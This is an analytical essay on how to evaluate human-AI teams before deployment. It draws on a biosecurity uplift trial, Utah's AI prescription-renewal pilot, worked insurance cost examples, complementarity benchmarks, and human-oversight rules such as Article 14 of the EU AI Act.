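A gain over unaided people is a bad result when the task could be misused to cause harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without language models. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

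People with internet access are a sensible baseline for measuring added risk, because anyone who might misuse AI already has that access. The strong benchmark doesn't apply because a language model can't do the laboratory work alone.

In a trial of a medical aid, the lack of a significant gain would be disappointing. Here it would be reassuring only with evidence that any increase in success is smaller than a tolerable margin, as in a non-inferiority trial. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without.

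Other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with language models than without them. Of the people with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with language models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

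The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those assigned to use them never uploaded an image for advice. People with more practice might have gained more. The models date from mid-2025 and are well behind current ones. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In early 2026, Utah began letting an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, without a physician approving each renewal after an initial review period. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, adds that the first 250 are counted separately for each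 class of drug and that physicians later check a random sample of about 10%.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published the agreement rates that a second company, Legion Health, must meet. The program moves to monthly random samples only after physicians have agreed with the company's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

Each stage therefore uses a physician's opinion as the reference point. If physicians disagree with the AI on 4 of 250 requests, their review can improve at most those four decisions, or 1.6%. This limit counts a harmless disagreement the same as a dangerous one. Rare errors are also easy to miss. An error that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250 and a 29% chance of not appearing in the first 1,250.

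Agreement can also hide mistakes that the physician and the AI both make. Because every disagreement counts against the AI, this measure can't show that the AI is better than a physician.

No published comparison appears to show that patients do as well after each reduction in review as they did before it. Doctronic reports that its AI matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026), but this is the company's own figure and again measures only agreement. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the Utah Medical Board has raised concerns about how physicians supervise the prescribing pilots.

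Utah's pilot of AI medication renewals is meant to produce evidence for legislators, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. The evidence would be better if the state kept full physician review for a random sample of renewals after the first stages and compared patient outcomes. Agreement with physicians doesn't measure the benefit to patients who can't easily see or afford a doctor and might otherwise run out of medicine.

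## Choosing the reference point for a deployment decision

An organization deciding whether to deploy an AI usually chooses between current practice and a team of staff and AI, and sometimes it could also use the AI alone. Both complementarity benchmarks compare how well these options perform, but the decision also depends on what each option costs and how much harm its errors do.

### A worked example

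Suppose an insurer's staff decide 80% of claims correctly, at a cost of $20 per claim. An AI gets 88% right for $1. Staff who see the AI's answer get 90% right for $15, because the AI saves them time. The insurer can compare the three by adding the expected cost of errors to the cost of the work:

- cost per case = cost of the work + error rate × cost of an error

| | Accuracy | Cost of the work | Total if an error costs $200 | Total if an error costs $1,000 |
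|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 80% | $20 | $60 | $220 |
| AI alone | 88% | $1 | $25 | $121 |
| Team | 90% | $15 | $35 | $115 |

The team passes the strong test, but at $200 per error the AI alone is $10 cheaper. The team makes two fewer errors per 100 claims, which saves $4 per claim, and it adds $14 of work. It becomes the cheapest option only when an error costs more than:

- added cost / added accuracy = $14 / 0.02 = $700

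If the AI is not allowed to act alone, the insurer should choose the team regardless of what an error costs, because the team is cheaper and more accurate than staff alone. The team would still be the right choice if the AI were 92% accurate and the team failed the strong test. Strong complementarity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deployment.

The same is true of weak complementarity. If each error costs $200, a team that was 79% accurate and cost $10 to run would fail the weak test, yet its total cost would be $52, compared with $60 for staff alone. A team that was 81% accurate and cost $25 to run would pass the test but cost more than staff alone, at $63.

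Small measurement errors can change the break-even figure a lot. If the team beats the AI by 2 points in a trial, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.5, the break-even cost per error could be anywhere from $400 to $2,800. An insurer whose errors cost $200 each can still rule out the team, but one whose errors cost $1,000 each needs a larger trial.

The example also assumes that every option handles the same cases. A cheap AI may reach people whose alternative is no service, as Utah's prescription pilot might. Current practice is also not always one person working alone, as the Swedish screening trials show.

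### When the weak benchmark is enough

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems implicitly expect strong complementarity, since otherwise they would use the human or the AI alone, whichever performs better. They consider weak complementarity a useful benchmark where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, or where the AI doesn't align with human values. This fits the example, in which the AI's score on its own affects the choice only if the AI may act alone.

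They also recommend the weak benchmark for high-stakes work such as radiology, where people might prevent rare but very harmful errors, but this recommendation is less convincing. If a hospital could use the AI alone and keeps radiologists to catch its worst mistakes, it needs to know whether the team makes fewer such mistakes than the AI alone. A comparison with unaided radiologists can't show this. Their other suggestion, a combined measure that weights each kind of error by the harm it is expected to cause, addresses the problem directly.

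In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers call for evaluating teams against both the human alone and the AI alone. Testing the AI alone is useful even where it isn't allowed to act alone, because the test shows what the restriction costs. In the insurance example, a rule against automated decisions costs $10 per claim if each error costs $200. An organization or legislature needs that figure to judge whether the rule is worth the cost.

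### Objections to the strong benchmark

In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that strong complementarity should not be the gold standard for human-AI work.

Ferrario and colleagues point out that strong complementarity is retrospective. Testing for it requires the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI about the patient in the room. Any measure of accuracy has this limitation, and it is a weaker objection to using the benchmark for deployment, which is a choice about how to handle many cases. Ferrario and colleagues give much the same reply, drawing on reliabilism, a philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a team's record of strong complementarity is evidence that its way of working is reliable, and so gives a patient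 some reason to accept its diagnosis.

The objection is partly right, because such evidence goes out of date when the AI, the staff or the cases change. It is also hard to renew once everyone uses the AI, since nobody then records what they would have decided without it. An organization could preserve the comparison by withholding the AI in a small random sample of cases, where that is safe.

Strong complementarity is also relative. A team that is right 61% of the time passes if its members are right 55% and 58% of the time, though all three may be too inaccurate to use. A person who always defers to an AI that makes no errors forms a perfectly reliable team, but that team fails because it can't beat the AI. Choosing between options still requires a relative comparison, but if none of them may be good enough, the organization should set a minimum standard or include "don't offer the service"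 among the options.

Another objection is that the benchmark leaves out fairness, transparency, workload and legal duties. Researchers can include some of these by using a broader measure of performance than accuracy, and Ferrario and colleagues accept that the definition allows this. But some values can't be traded off against others. If the law gives applicants a right to an explanation, an option that can't provide one is unavailable however accurate it is. Such requirements should determine which options are compared.

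The strongest objection is that the test ignores the extra work a team requires. A team passes whether it beats its better member by a tenth of a point or by ten points, however much work that takes. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory that compares voices on robbery calls with recordings of suspects. The examiner and the software usually agree, so combining them adds little accuracy, but every extra check takes scarce expert time and has to withstand cross-examination. They conclude that the laboratory should not make complementarity its target.

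They propose a measure of net gain:

- net gain = (loss of the better member − loss of the team) − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement the institution will accept per unit of cost. It could come from an internal rule, from precedents such as the amounts health services will pay for a given benefit, or from consultation with experts and the people affected. If an error costs L dollars, λ is 1/L, and the insurer's net gain is 0.02 − 14/L, which is positive when L is above $700, as before.

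The formula gives that answer only if "cost" means what the team adds to the cost of its better member. Ferrario and colleagues define it as the resources needed to sustain the interaction, which could be read as the team's full $15. That reading can reverse the result. Suppose the AI were only 70% accurate and an error cost $100. Total costs, including errors, would be $40 for staff, $31 for the AI and $25 for the team. Charging the full $15 would give the team a net gain of 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the formula would rule out the team even though it is the cheapest overall and the most accurate. The formula also applies only to teams that pass the strong test, so it can't be used to assess a team that is slightly less accurate than its better member but much cheaper.

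Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement. They would rather organizations monitor performance, report incidents, retest after updates and keep staff competent. A mandate could also reward organizations for choosing a worse AI. In the insurance example, replacing the 88% AI with a 70% one would make the strong test easier to pass.

### Evidence before adoption

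*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 policies from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Green concludes that most research shows people can't reliably do the oversight these policies assign to them. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. The policies can therefore make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto junior employees.

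Some policies also contradict themselves. On Green's reading, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges may use risk scores as long as the scores don't change their decisions. If the scores don't change any decisions, they can't improve them, so a court that followed this rule would fail even the weak test.

Green would have agencies justify an algorithm in writing and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must first show by experiment that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests starting with laypeople, because such studies are quick, then testing the practitioners who will use the system, and monitoring their overrides after adoption. The proper role of the algorithm depends on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual judgment:

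| | Little judgment needed | Much judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Where people remain the main decision-makers, this amounts to requiring weak complementarity before adoption. Green warns that when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgment, too much human involvement could make decisions worse, a problem the strong benchmark detects.

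One argument against Green's approach is that it requires evidence for a change but not for current practice, even if current practice is poor. While the insurer waits for evidence, each claim costs $25 more than it would with the team. A randomized pilot reduces this cost because the team handles some of the claims while the insurer collects evidence. Green's caution is easier to defend for courts and welfare agencies, whose decisions people can't refuse. Green also argues that better oversight can't justify some systems, such as facial recognition that violates basic rights. This is a reason to exclude such systems before comparing accuracy.

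### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As appropriate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

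- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

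Article 14 contains no performance test, such as a share of errors that overseers must catch or a requirement that the team beat either the people or the AI. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, but that figure describes only the AI system. Under *Article 15*, the Commission must also encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, but neither article requires anyone to measure the team.

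The word "effectively" could still imply a test. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The paper reads Article 22 as concerning whether a person took part in the decision, and Article 14 as requiring oversight that works. It adds that a threshold is hard to set when nobody knows how safe is safe enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 14 as a relatively non-prescriptive standard and argues that it presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents.

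Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, asking for example whether there is a stop button and whether staff have heard of automation bias. This costs little, but a system could pass even if its overseers miss most errors. Researchers could instead watch overseers at work and count the faulty outputs they catch and the overrides they get right. This would test whether the law's aim is being met, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after the system is updated. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using experiments where a checklist leaves doubt.

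If regulators do choose a performance test, the purpose of Article 14 suggests comparing the AI with its overseers to the same AI without them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as reducing the occurrence and severity of harms, and the harms in question come from using the AI. The test is then T > A, with less harm, instead of higher accuracy, counting as better performance. A team could pass the weak test and fail this one, as the fake-review team did when performance was measured by accuracy.

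These rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU has postponed both dates, and the Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

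### Unequal errors and unequal groups

Average accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose that among 1,000 patients an AI alone misses 20 cases of a disease and raises 60 false alarms, while a team misses 10 and raises 90. The AI is right 92% of the time and the team 90%, so the team fails the strong test. But if a missed case costs $10,000 and a false alarm $200, the AI's errors cost $212,000 and the team's $118,000. Even if the team's extra work adds $14 per patient, the team is $80,000 cheaper. It remains cheaper as long as a missed case costs more than $2,000.

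An average can also hide a group for whom the team is a step backward. Suppose one in five of the insurer's claims is handwritten and the AI reads handwriting badly:

| | Typed (80% of claims) | Handwritten (20%) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI alone | 92% | 72% | 88% |
| Team | 94% | 74% | 90% |

The overall figures are the same as before and the team still passes both tests, but people who submit handwritten claims now get worse decisions than they did from staff alone. If the AI may not act alone, the insurer can do better than using the team for every claim by giving the team only the typed claims and leaving the handwritten ones to unaided staff. This raises accuracy to 91.2% and, at $200 per error, lowers the total cost from $35 to $33.60.

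A split like this isn't always possible. The group may be too small to measure reliably, or the law may forbid treating its members differently. The minimum checklist that Ferrario and colleagues give for reporting on such systems includes results for each relevant group, both for the team and for each team member alone, which would at least show which groups the errors affect.

### When the AI improves

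A team can lose strong complementarity even if neither the staff nor the AI gets worse. Suppose a new version of the insurer's AI is 95% accurate, and staff who use it are right 94% of the time. The team has improved by four points, but it no longer meets the strong benchmark because it is less accurate than the AI alone.

| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, total at $200 per error | $25 | $11 |
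| Team, total at $200 per error | $35 | $27 |
| Strong complementarity | Yes | No |

The upgrade saves $8 per claim if the AI may not act alone, but an insurer requiring strong complementarity would have to turn it down. If the AI may act alone, the team is no longer worth its extra expense at any error cost.

In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a sufficiently capable AI does better without the person. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which draws partly on the 2024 meta-analysis, makes an exception for teams with a deliberately designed way of working.

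People's skills also change. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" because the AI assistance in their fact-checking study stopped helping once the raters had become more skilled. A report of strong complementarity therefore needs to include the test date and the model version.

The decision should also depend on how easily it can be reversed. An insurer can switch off an AI in a day but may need years to replace experienced staff. If the AI alone comes out slightly ahead, there is a case for keeping some staff doing the work until the result has held up.

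### Keeping people for rare failures or accountability

Suppose the insurer's AI makes a $1 million error on one claim in 10,000. This adds $100 to the expected cost of every claim, far more than ordinary errors do, but preventing all the $1 million errors would raise accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. If people caught half of them, they would save $50 per claim. Catching 14% would cover their extra $14 per claim, even if they improved nothing else.

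An ordinary trial can't measure how often staff catch rare, disastrous failures. If such a failure occurs in about one claim in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that a trial of 10,000 claims will contain none. The insurer could instead insert known failures and count how many of them staff notice, much as Langer and colleagues suggest. It should do this sparingly, because people who expect frequent errors look harder than they would in normal work. The test should also count the damage staff do, since someone who catches one disaster may cause another by overriding a correct answer.

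Accountability is a separate reason to keep people involved. A claimant may want someone who can explain the decision, hear an appeal and take responsibility, and accuracy doesn't measure any of this. In the original example, if each error costs $200, having a person decide every claim costs $10 more than using the AI alone, so the insurer can ask whether accountability is worth that much. The insurer can also look for cheaper ways to provide accountability, such as a human appeal for anyone who wants one. Green would place the responsibility on the leaders who choose the system.

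Keeping a person accountable for decisions achieves little if that person has no real influence over them. An employee who has a few seconds per claim and no authority to depart from the AI can't prevent the errors they may be blamed for. Records of overrides help reveal this problem. If staff almost never override the AI, or their overrides are wrong more often than right, the arrangement isn't providing the control that accountability requires.

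### Whether to redesign the team or drop it

Headroom helps an organization decide whether a disappointing team is worth improving. Suppose staff are right on 8% of the insurer's claims where the original AI is wrong. Headroom is then 8 points, and the team, which beats the AI by 2, has a capture rate of 25%. For the person's work to pay for itself, the team needs a capture rate above:

- added cost / (headroom × cost of an error)

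| Cost of an error | Value of the whole headroom, per claim | Capture rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $16 | 88% |
| $700 | $56 | 25% |
| $2,000 | $160 | 9% |

At $200 per error, even perfect choices between the two answers would gain only $2 per claim after the cost of the extra work, so the insurer should stop having staff review every claim if it is allowed to. At $2,000, the present team pays for itself, and a better one could save up to another $120 per claim. The $2 and $120 figures are optimistic because the oracle benefits from lucky guesses. If the insurer can estimate a ceiling that doesn't rely on hindsight, it should use that instead.

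Redesign can also mean less human work. Suppose staff review only the fifth of claims the AI is least sure about. The work costs $1 + 0.2 × $14 = $3.80 per claim. If that fifth contains the team's entire two-point gain, the total at $200 per error is $23.80, which is less than for the AI alone. If it contains only half the gain, the total is $25.80, and the AI alone is still cheaper. The redesign's success depends on whether the claims the AI is unsure about are ones people can get right. They were in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, but not in the study by Xu and colleagues, which used varied questions.

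A poor result despite large headroom suggests a fault in how the team works. In the four clinical studies where teams did worse than the AI, the counts that Campagner and colleagues report imply headroom of 9 to 14 points. All four studies simulated the AI, and a real one might leave less headroom, but those teams could have gained a lot by choosing better.

The remedy depends on the kind of mistake. Green notes that asking people for a preliminary answer before they see the AI's can improve their decisions. The clinicians in these studies already worked that way, and their main problem was sticking to their first answer when the AI was right. A better fit for that problem is to require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override, a practice Green describes and says needs testing. Campagner and colleagues recommend that the AI show where it is unreliable or offer alternative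 hypotheses, and they warn that persuasive explanations can make people defer too much.

If the AI may not act alone, the team only has to improve on people, so the most it can gain by choosing between the two answers is the AI-only-correct share, not the headroom. For the insurer this share is 16 points, and the team already gains 10 of them. If the share is small, even a well-designed team can't improve accuracy much, and the AI is worth using only if it saves time. If the AI neither improves accuracy nor saves time, the organization should have people decide without it.
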